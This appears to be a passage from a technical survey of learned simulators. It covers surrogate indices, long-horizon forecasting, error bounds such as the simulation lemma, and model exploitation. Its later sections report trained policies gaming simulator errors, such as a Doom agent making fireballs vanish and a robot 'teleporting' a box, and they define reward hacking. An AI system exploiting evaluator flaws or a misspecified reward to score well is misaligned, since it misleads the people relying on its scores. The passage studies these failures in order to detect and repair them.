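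*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar evidence from a business that wanted to raise its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting policy optimised on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Policies learned from the index gave similar results to policies learned from the true outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

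### What online platforms have found

Sigerson and colleagues held a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how well short experiments predict long-term effects. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. They suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make more interesting papers. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. Participants expected reversals mainly in changes to content quality, in games that push hard for immediate revenue, and in some pricing experiments.

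These judgements come from people who run many experiments, but their record is selective because teams tend to stop a test early when the results are obviously bad, so few harmful changes have long-term data. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

The largest public comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms in total. An index built from 14 days of data would have led to the same launch decisions as the effect measured over 63 days about 95% of the time.

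That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the 63-day results were statistically inconclusive. A rule of never launching anything would therefore have agreed at least 79% of the time. The results for launches are more informative. The 63-day result confirmed 79% of the changes that the index would have launched, and the index found 65% of the changes that deserved a launch on the 63-day result. It would never have launched a change whose 63-day effect was significantly negative. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable, because two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many experiments and about 53% more would make up the loss. This works only if the company has enough equally good ideas to test.

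The 63-day average also includes the 14 days that the index used, and 63 days may be too short for a reversal to appear. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of its usual quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts and other items displayed to them. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. A company that decided at one month would have chosen wrongly in both cases.

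Workshop participants also agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome. For example, a company can predict the effect on daily users at six months from the effect in the first week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The job-training result seems to contradict this, mostly because it was judged by a stricter standard. The early employment effect was too large by a factor of nearly two, but it had the right sign, which is enough for many launch decisions. Deciding whether the programme was worth its cost would also have required an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

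The short-run version of a long-term outcome also has weaknesses. Monthly active users, for example, has no obvious early version in a test that lasts less than a month. A week of travel bookings reveals little because people book travel infrequently, and early revenue can mislead when a platform earns it by annoying its users. Still, participants were sceptical of elaborate indices, partly because managers want to know why a number moved and stop trusting one that nobody can explain.

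Most of them expected an index fitted to ordinary records to be biased, because free time can affect both the early signals and the later outcome. The best test comes from Pandora, a music service that varied the number of ads listeners heard in a 21-month experiment. Researchers then tried to recover the measured long-term effects with observational methods, including extensive statistical controls and comparisons of the same listeners over time. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Because an index often has narrow error bars, a biased estimate can look precise.

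A surrogate can also stop working once people try to improve it. One participant described a company whose past experiments show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends every user a notification every seventh day, day-7 engagement rises for a reason absent from those experiments, so they no longer support the prediction for day 60.

### Correcting for hidden confounding

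A company with many completed experiments can estimate the link between sessions and retention without comparing heavy and light users. Randomisation balances free time between the arms of each experiment, on average. If past changes that raised sessions by 0.2 tended to raise retention by 0.2 points, the estimated effect of an extra session is 1 point rather than the misleading 2. Statisticians call experiments used this way *instruments*.

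Chance differences between an experiment's arms complicate this. The treated arm may happen to contain people with slightly more free time, which raises both its sessions and its retention. When the real effects are small, these chance differences dominate the comparison across experiments and reintroduce the confounding. Bibaut and colleagues address this by splitting each experiment's users in two and combining measurements from separate halves, whose chance differences are unrelated.

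*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to justify replacing the short-term metric it used for decisions. Netflix had computed the new metric for 257 tests by the time the paper was written. Few companies have enough long experiments to do the same, since fitting an index to past experiments takes at least as many experiments as the index has signals. But analysts can use even a handful of long experiments to check whether an existing index works and to correct its predictions.

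*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses indirect measurements of the hidden factor. In job training, that factor might be ability or motivation, which affects both early employment and later earnings. A test score from before the training and a survey taken after it each reflect the factor imperfectly. Under assumptions about what else each measurement depends on, an analyst can use both to remove the factor's influence. On data from Job Corps, a training programme, the method closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. It still assumes that the early signals carry the whole effect, so in the ranking example it could correct +0.4 to +0.2 but would miss the 0.5 points lost through distrust.

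Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, treat each past experiment as one data point rather than modelling individual users. They find the past experiments whose early effects most resemble the new experiment's, and use their later effects to predict the new one's. If the effects of earlier changes that traded trust for clicks faded in a recognisable way, this method can pick up the pattern even if no one measured trust. The researchers used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days, and they report better predictions than competing methods. The method depends on relevant precedents, so it offers little help with a change unlike anything the company has tried.

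### Forecasting a year of prescriptions from four weeks

A learned simulator can also start from early signals and generate the rest of the sequence. The health-advertising model mentioned earlier, from Wang's *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026), does this for a US advertising campaign for a heart drug.

The model keeps a summary of each patient's history, updates it every week with the advertisements the patient saw, and predicts the chance $h$ of a new prescription in the following week, given none so far. It combines the weekly chances into the probability of a prescription by week $k$:

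$$F(k) = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{k}(1 - h_m)$$

For example, a weekly chance of 0.07% becomes about 3.3% over 48 weeks. The formula also keeps the predicted total from falling over time.

Four weeks into the campaign, the model forecast 691 new prescriptions by week 52 among nearly 22,000 test patients. The actual number was 711, so the forecast was off by 2.9%. From week 26, it forecast 208, and the actual number was 206. The strongest baseline of a different type used decision trees but combined weekly probabilities in the same way. Its errors ranged from 13.6% at week 4 to 33.1% at week 26. A common industry method, which trains a separate classifier for each forecast date, had an error of more than 2,500%. For distant dates, its training data included everyone who had received a prescription, but only those non-recipients whom the company had tracked for long enough. It therefore learned a prescription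 rate near 90%, when the actual rate was about 3%.

Wang also trained the model to predict each patient's advertising for the following week. Prescriptions are rare, so the model learns little from them about how patients' histories develop, but every week provides an example of advertising. Without this extra task, the error was 5.2% at week 4 and 11.1% at week 26. Wang calls the evidence supportive but inconclusive. Random variation in a count of 711 is about 3.7%, so the difference at week 4 could easily be due to chance.

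The results come from one campaign in one country, and Wang tuned the new model but left the baselines at their standard settings. The model had no clear advantage over the decision trees in predicting visits to specialists, which were about ten times more common than prescriptions. At week 39, with only 76 prescriptions still to come, the model's forecast was off by 23.4%.

The most serious limit is that every model in the comparison received the advertisements each patient would see through week 52, which nobody knows at week 4. Wang acknowledges this and was still testing a version that predicts future advertising. The advertising records may also have revealed part of the outcome. A patient's record stops once the patient responds, so an absence of advertising is a sign of a response. Wang says this is why the model predicted more responses, not fewer, when all future advertising was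 removed. The comparison between models is still fair in this respect, since they all had the same information, but a real forecast at week 4 could have an error considerably higher than 2.9%.

The simulator was also little help in choosing how much to advertise. When Wang varied future advertising from a quarter to twice the recorded amount, the predicted share of patients visiting a specialist stayed between 31.0% and 31.2%. The advertising may have had little effect, or the way the company chose its audience may have hidden a larger effect. To measure the effect, Wang recommends experiments, such as withholding advertising from a random group.

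## How prediction errors grow over a simulated sequence

A simulator can be accurate one step ahead and badly wrong fifty steps ahead. Its errors grow because each prediction becomes the input for the next and because a new policy leads the simulator into situations that the logged data do not cover.

Suppose the sepsis simulator predicts a blood pressure of 68 at four o'clock when the real patient's would have been 64. The policy then chooses a dose for a patient at 68, and the simulator predicts that patient's response. The prediction for eight o'clock therefore adds a new error to the old one. Ordinary maximum likelihood training does not prevent this, because it fits every step from a real recorded state rather than a predicted one.

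*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik et al., 2026) describes the same problem in a model that generates video of a robot arm. The model receives six recent frames and the arm's planned movements, generates the next five frames, and adds them to its history. In training, the history is always real footage, but after a few rounds of use it consists entirely of generated frames. Within seconds, a bowl on the table can become a shapeless blob. Bardhan and colleagues argue that more footage would not fix this, because real footage never contains the model's own mistakes.

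In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested how a new policy affects a simulator's error. They fitted the simulator to data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and measured the error on what each later version did. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the simulator had more data, so a large dataset helps somewhat even outside the situations it records.

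### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far these errors can distort the value of one fixed policy. It needs a measure of one-step error. The *total variation distance* between the real distribution $P$ of next states and the simulated one $\hat P$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left| P(s') - \hat P(s') \right|$$

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. If a patient has a 90% chance of staying stable and a 10% chance of getting worse, and the simulator predicts 88% and 12%, the distance is 0.02. Let $d$ be the largest such distance in any state. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator predicts them correctly. A policy's value then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

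The value of a state is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Writing this for the real value $V$ and the simulated value $\hat V$, and subtracting, gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

The difference in the round brackets is the cost of getting only the next step wrong. At most $d$ of the probability is misplaced, and moving it from one state to another changes the value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining part is the error from the next state onward. If $E$ is the largest value error in any state, that part is at most $\gamma E$. Therefore

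$$E \le \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma} + \gamma E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any step and affect all the reward that follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.001$, the limit is 9.9 on the scale of 0 to 100.

This argument charges the full $d$ again at every step, even for simulated futures that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove the double counting. They show that after $t$ steps the real and simulated distributions still overlap by at least $(1-d)^t$. In the worst case, the rest of the probability differs by the full reward of 1 at every step, which gives

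$$E \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1-(1-d)^t\right] = \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)}$$

For the same numbers the limit falls only from 9.9 to 9.0, but the gap widens quickly as the one-step error grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$:

| One-step error $d$ | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

An original limit of 990 on a scale that ends at 100 conveys nothing.

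Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit, which proves that no smaller limit is possible. In a medical version of the case, a patient in reality stays healthy forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the simulator wrongly includes a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of a permanent illness with no reward. The real value is 100 and the simulated value is 91.0.

The time scale matters as much as the simulator's accuracy. A one-step error of 0.001 can distort the value by at most 0.9% of its maximum when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, by 9% when it is 0.99, and by 50% when it is 0.999. A simulator that predicts next week's result well enough may therefore be too inaccurate to predict next year's.

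Lobel and Parr extend the lemma from a single policy to the choice between policies. The policy that scores best in the simulator can be worse than the truly best one by up to twice the limit. In the example, that is 18 points, because the simulator may overrate the first policy by 9 and underrate the second by 9. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight form to derive a "safe horizon" for planning.

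### Why the limit can be far from the real error

The simulated illness is permanent in the example that reaches the limit. If simulated patients had a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each step, the value error would be 0.9 instead of 9.0, with the same $d$. Many real systems recover in this way. For example, a user who skips the app on Tuesday may return on Wednesday. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel, while the lemma allows for every error being in the same direction.

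Total variation distance also does not measure how large a mistake is. If a patient's blood pressure will certainly be 72.0 and the simulator predicts 72.1 with certainty, the error is too small to matter to a doctor, but the distance is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions do not overlap.

The real error can exceed the limit that a builder calculates. The lemma requires the largest error in any state the policy could reach, but a builder can measure only the average error on held-out records, which may not include all of those states. Putting that average into the formula therefore doesn't give a guaranteed limit. The simulator that left out the severity of illness would have passed such a check easily and still been wrong about the drug.

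### Measured drift in generated video

Robot video is useful for measuring error growth because researchers can replay recorded movements in a model and compare its frames with the real footage. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compares twelve world models that differ in how they compress images. Each model generated 64 seconds of video for each of 256 recordings. The model built on Wan 2.2, an existing video system, was the most accurate at first, but by about nine seconds its frames matched the real ones less closely than those of every model in a family called CADRE. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real video grew by 14.5 points per second for Wan 2.2, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 for the CADRE models. None of the twelve models collapsed completely, but Wan 2.2 would have ranked first in a five-second test despite being less accurate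 than the CADRE models in a one-minute simulation.

*Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which two versions of a model differed little at first but more as the rollout approached 64 frames. *WALL-SS* (2026) reports quality by elapsed time over rollouts of up to 60 seconds, because an average over the whole video can hide a late collapse if the early frames are good.

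*LongForcing* (2026) points out that training that scores only the first few seconds cannot correct a failure that first appears later. The paper also finds that the model's internal representation of the scene shifts in a consistent direction as the rollout continues, which makes errors less likely to cancel out.

Bardhan and colleagues tried to slow the drift by training the model on its own output. Their method generates up to nine clips in a row, produces 16 possible continuations, and reinforces those closest to the real footage. Over 11-second rollouts, a measure of visible difference fell by 14% on the external cameras, and the new model beat the old one in about 98% of paired comparisons. Both models' predictions still got worse as the rollouts went on. The method also needs real footage of the same movements for comparison, so it trains the model to handle its own mistakes but not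 actions that nobody recorded.

These tests last about a minute at most. A simulator of six-month retention needs the same kind of test over six months, using older records that run that long.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

The common practical response is to keep rollouts short. Janner and colleagues first derived a version of the lemma that separates the effect of changing the policy from the simulator's error on the old data. Taken literally, this bound is too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a model error of 0.001, and a total variation distance of 0.01 between the old and new policies, it allows a value error of about 420, even though values only range from 0 to 100.

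The *branched rollouts* method starts from a state picked at random from the records, runs the simulator for $k$ steps under the current policy, and adds the results to the training data. It replaces a few long rollouts from the beginning of the recorded sequences with many short ones from all stages. A learned value function estimates the total future reward from the state reached after step $k$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the model as "trusted only over short windows".

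In the theory, the best rollout length was $k = 0$, meaning no simulator at all. Short rollouts were justified only after Janner and colleagues used the measured growth of error under new policies, which was slower than the theory had assumed. In their experiments on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps of experience to match what a method without a simulator achieved in 3 million. But the "real" robots were programs in a physics engine, and the method kept collecting new data from them as it learned, which it could not do at that rate if each outcome took years.

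Short rollouts work poorly when the important outcome comes after they end. Fifteen steps of the sepsis simulator cover 60 hours, and damage to the lungs or kidneys may appear later. A four-week rollout of the sensational ranking would include the extra sessions but not the users lost by month six. The value function must then estimate the later outcome, but its training records may contain no loss of trust like the one the new ranking causes. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a policy trained only on rewards inside the shortest possible branches maximizes only immediate reward.

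Rollout length need not be fixed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts it according to where the simulator appears reliable. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) stop a rollout only when the networks in an ensemble disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data. On most of their long benchmark tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Rollouts this long required a change to the networks that limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions in one test began to diverge after about ten steps. Ni and colleagues also argue that short rollouts can produce inflated value estimates.

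### Accurate predictions and good decisions

When a simulator is used to choose actions, where its errors fall matters as well as how large they are. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a standard task in which a controller moves a cart to balance a pole on it. They took a simulator whose controller earned a reward of 176 and altered only the simulator's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood the simulator assigned to held-out data rose slightly. The planned movements were much the same as before except around step 25, when a small error in the simulator changed the outcome.

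Lambert and colleagues searched for that failure deliberately, so finding it proves that such simulators exist but not that they are common. Their broader test of 1,000 simulators of the cart and 2,400 of a running robot is better evidence about ordinary training. They found no clear relation between likelihood and reward when they measured likelihood on data from the full range of situations, and a stronger relation on data from expert controllers. They call the general problem *objective mismatch*, because training rewards accurate prediction while the user wants good decisions.

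Some errors are harmless. Suppose a simulator cannot predict whether a user will watch a cooking video or a football video next. If the reward is the same and the user is equally likely to return either way, the error does not affect the estimated value of any ranking. A small error in the chance that an annoyed user deletes the app would matter far more, because deleting the app ends all later visits.

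Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. A simulator with rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde p$ is *value equivalent* to the real system, with rewards $r$ and transitions $p$, if in every state

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[v(s')]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p}[v(s')]\big]$$

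for every policy $\pi$ and value function $v$ in a chosen set. The simulator may get any detail wrong as long as this sum stays the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss such a simulator even when one is available, because a model too small to capture everything may use its capacity on details that don't affect value. They argue that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that learned its own model for planning.

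As the set of policies and value functions grows, the simulator can ignore fewer details. If the set is rich enough, only a perfect model of the system qualifies. A simulator can therefore be good enough to compare two finished rankings but not to search through a very large number of combinations of weights. Fitting a simulator to preserve value also requires value functions, and when the outcome takes years, the builder has to estimate them from records made under old policies.

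## How policies exploit a simulator's errors

Picking the highest-scoring policy from a list is enough to produce a misleading score. Suppose a company runs 100 finished policies through a simulator, and all of them have a true value of 0.50. The simulator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 such estimates is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winning policy scores about 0.63 in the simulator but delivers 0.50 after launch.

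The bias comes from choosing the policy with the highest estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions in general. The bias grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 0.04 with three to 0.19 with 10,000. It shrinks when the policies differ in true value, because the best policy then tends to have the highest estimate. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's numbers in 2007.

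### Training searches for the errors

Selecting from a list of policies can exploit a simulator's error only if a policy on the list already happens to benefit from it. Training constructs new policies and keeps any change that raises the score, even if the gain comes from an error in the simulator.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in each of 100 situations. The two actions are always equally good, so every policy has a true value of 0.50. But in each situation, the simulator overrates one action and underrates the other by the same amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. If a policy chooses at random, its 100 errors mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 random policies therefore scores about 0.63, as before.

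A training algorithm can try both actions in each situation and keep the one that scores higher. All 100 errors then raise the policy's score, by about 0.40 in total. The trained policy scores 0.90, but its true value is still 0.50. Random search would have to try more than a quadrillion policies to find such a score, while training needs only 100 comparisons. This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well because of the simulator's errors and does worse in reality.

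The example assumes that the simulator's errors are equally small everywhere. In practice, they are larger where there are few logged data, and a policy can move into those situations during training. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that optimisation can systematically exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

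A common safeguard is to split the records in two, train the policy with a model of one half, and evaluate it with a model of the other. This removes the bias in the first example, because the second model's random errors are no more likely to favour the winner than any other candidate. It doesn't correct errors that both models share. If the logs contain no loss of trust, for instance, simulators fitted to either half will overrate the sensational ranking.

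Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the overstatement can be arbitrarily large even with split data, randomly assigned treatments, and an accurate, stable model from a family flexible enough to represent the truth. One cause is regularisation, the standard practice of restraining a flexible model so that it doesn't fit noise. Where data are thin, regularisation pulls predictions towards a default. Splitting the data leaves both halves thin in the same places, so the models trained on each half err in the same direction. The error is small on cases typical of the old policy but can be large on cases the new policy favours.

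Bastani and colleagues also simulated the real problem of assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. In their simulation, no assignment rule could beat a random one, yet the usual model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60%. That is within the 22–75% range that published studies had estimated for real refugees. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies produced estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, and these supported a gain. But the original method would have reported a gain even if there had been none. Of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that reported benefits from a data-driven policy, 53 had used model-based evaluation.

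### A game agent that stopped the monsters from firing

The best-known early case of model exploitation comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded random play, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

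In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, certain movements made it vanish. These moves have no such effect in the real game. The world model only approximated the game's behaviour, and the controller found sequences of moves for which the model's predictions broke the game's rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network". The controller also received the world model's internal memory as an input, which made exploits easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

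The remedy that they tried was to make the simulator more random. Their world model predicts a distribution over the next frame and draws from it, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the draws vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
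| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the trained controller survived almost to the limit in the simulator but scored slightly worse in the real game than a policy that moves at random, which scores about 210. A longer version of the paper attributes this result to a separate fault. With so little randomness, the world model never switched from "no fireball" to "fireball", so the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller could therefore survive without discovering a trick, and it had no chance to learn to dodge.

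Higher temperatures helped for two reasons. First, they made the simulator's responses more random. A trick such as extinguishing a fireball works only if the simulator responds in a particular way to a particular series of moves, so the randomness made it less reliable and it earned less. Second, the randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason, so a controller that could survive it had some margin for error in the real game. Too much randomness left the controller little to learn from, and at a temperature of 1.30 its real score fell again.

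Scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best setting. A larger problem is that nobody could have picked 1.15 from the simulated scores, which fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing by them would have led to 0.10. Finding the best setting required scores from the real game, and a company with a six-month outcome would have to choose without real results. Adding noise also can't make up for something the simulator leaves out altogether, such as the loss of trust.

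### A humanoid robot and a box that jumped into its hand

Larger and more realistic simulators have not removed the problem. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a video world model, shows the model generating a successful grasp where the real robot fails, which rewards the policy for a failed grasp. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies trained on such footage may learn to exploit the model's biases instead of learning actions that work.

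In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) looked for these exploits and used them to repair the simulator. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter video world model, starting from 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving about and handling objects without a set task. A second model predicted from each frame whether the robot was doing the task.

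Policies trained by reinforcement learning in this simulator soon learned to earn the reward without grasping anything. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box towards itself with what the paper calls an "invisible force". Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. These recordings covered exactly the movements that the simulator had got wrong. The researchers added them to the training data, retrained the world model and looked for new exploits.

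They went through seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. When they replayed the two exploits in the repaired model, the box no longer moved by itself. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

It is hard to tell how much of that success came from the repair, because Amigo and colleagues report no success rate for a policy trained before the repair. Comparisons with two other methods help a little. A policy that imitated human demonstrations, without a simulator, succeeded 7 times in 10, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish that from 8. A policy trained in the repaired simulator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded once. Repairing the simulator therefore did not guarantee a good policy, though the paper doesn't establish whether PPO failed because it found further exploits or for some other reason.

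The repair is still the most direct answer to model exploitation, since running the policy exposes the faults that matter. But it depends on quick and harmless trials. A simulated episode on this task lasts 6.4 seconds, and a failed grasp does little harm. Seven rounds with a six-month outcome would take three and a half years, and no hospital could give patients a treatment policy just to see what happened if it suspected that the policy exploited a simulator.

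A study of a walking robot's learned simulator provides evidence that more accurate predictions don't guarantee a better policy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot, trained walking policies in many versions of it, and tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator. Every version Singh trained from scratch, including one that predicted the robot's next state more accurately than the released model, produced policies that fell or stood still. The learned simulator's handling of falls plausibly contributed. The released code trains the fall predictor only on recorded states, not simulated ones, and the released recording contains no falls.

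Singh also made 18 copies of the released model and trained each further on new data. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. The original had produced policies that walked, but 13 of the copies produced policies that failed, which is a clear case of better prediction leading to worse policies. Singh built the physics simulator, and no test used a real robot, so the figures measure agreement between two simulators.

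### Reversed rankings

These failures might be faults of particular simulators that better engineering could remove. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, in one precise sense, every imperfect simulator can be exploited. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its value in the simulator. The simulator is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

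$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The first policy is better in reality but the second is better in the simulator, so a company that trusts the simulator to compare them will choose the worse one. The definition concerns only the order of the policies, which a simulator can get right even if its user numbers for both are wrong.

The main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, a simulator avoids reversals only if its ranking of the policies exactly matches their real ranking, or if all the policies have the same value in the simulator or in reality.

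Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In reality, raising either one increases value at a rate of 1.0. In the simulator, the first rate is correct but the second is 1.1. Lowering the first probability by 0.0105 and raising the second by 0.0100 changes the real value by $-0.0105 + 0.0100 = -0.0005$ and the simulated value by $-0.0105 + 0.0110 = +0.0005$. The adjustment makes the policy worse in reality but better in the simulator, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair.

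An adjustment of this kind exists wherever the real and simulated values rise most steeply in different directions. The paper proves that if the two directions instead agree throughout some small region of policies, the simulator ranks all policies correctly, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in one region and diverge in another. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, does not help, because the theorem still applies to both sets.

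The theorem does not show that the reversals are large, or that a given training run will find them. In the example, a wrong choice lowers the real value by only 0.0005. Ordinary training would not make that choice, because following the simulator's steepest direction raises both probabilities, which improves the real value too. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. Evidence that training can find large ones comes from experiments such as those with the game and the humanoid.

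The theorem also does not cover short lists of finished policies. A simulator may well order two rankings correctly, but no one has found a general condition on the task that determines for which lists an imperfect simulator can be safe.

### The relation to reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the reward its designers specified but badly on the goal they intended. If a company rewards its ranking system for sessions when it wants retention, the system may raise sessions at the expense of retention, even with a perfect simulator. In model exploitation, the reward is right but the predicted consequences are wrong. The formal definitions differ only in whether the conflicting rankings of policies come from two rewards or two models of the world.

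*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The proof starts with two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It then defines a new reward for each action in each state, based on how much more often the worse policy takes that action there in reality than the better policy does. The worse policy scores higher under this new reward, with no simulator involved.

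Some errors in the reward can't be recast as errors in the simulator. Suppose a video service's reward depends only on which videos it shows, and the designers have rewarded the wrong ones. The simulator's predictions of what users do next then have no effect on any policy's value. Errors in those predictions therefore couldn't reverse the ranking of policies as the wrong reward does, and a better simulator wouldn't correct the ranking.

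A simulator that predicts the reward as well as the next state can have both faults at once. The humanoid's policies exploited errors in the world model or in the model that judged the frames, and new recordings from the robot were used to correct both models.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals are unavoidable, but the paper also shows when large ones are impossible. A simulator is *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator. This can only happen if the simulator's error on at least one of the two policies is more than $\varepsilon$. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits the error on any one policy, so a simulator cannot be $\varepsilon$-exploitable when that limit is $\varepsilon$ or less.

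Solving for the longest horizon that meets this condition gives the *safe horizon*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest one-step error of $\delta$, measured by total variation distance, it is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula refers to the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that carry much weight under a discount factor $\gamma$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$ and a one-step error of $\delta = 0.01$,

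$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11$$

An effective horizon of 11 steps corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The highest possible value is also 11, so the tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum. If each step is a day, the guarantee covers about 11 days.

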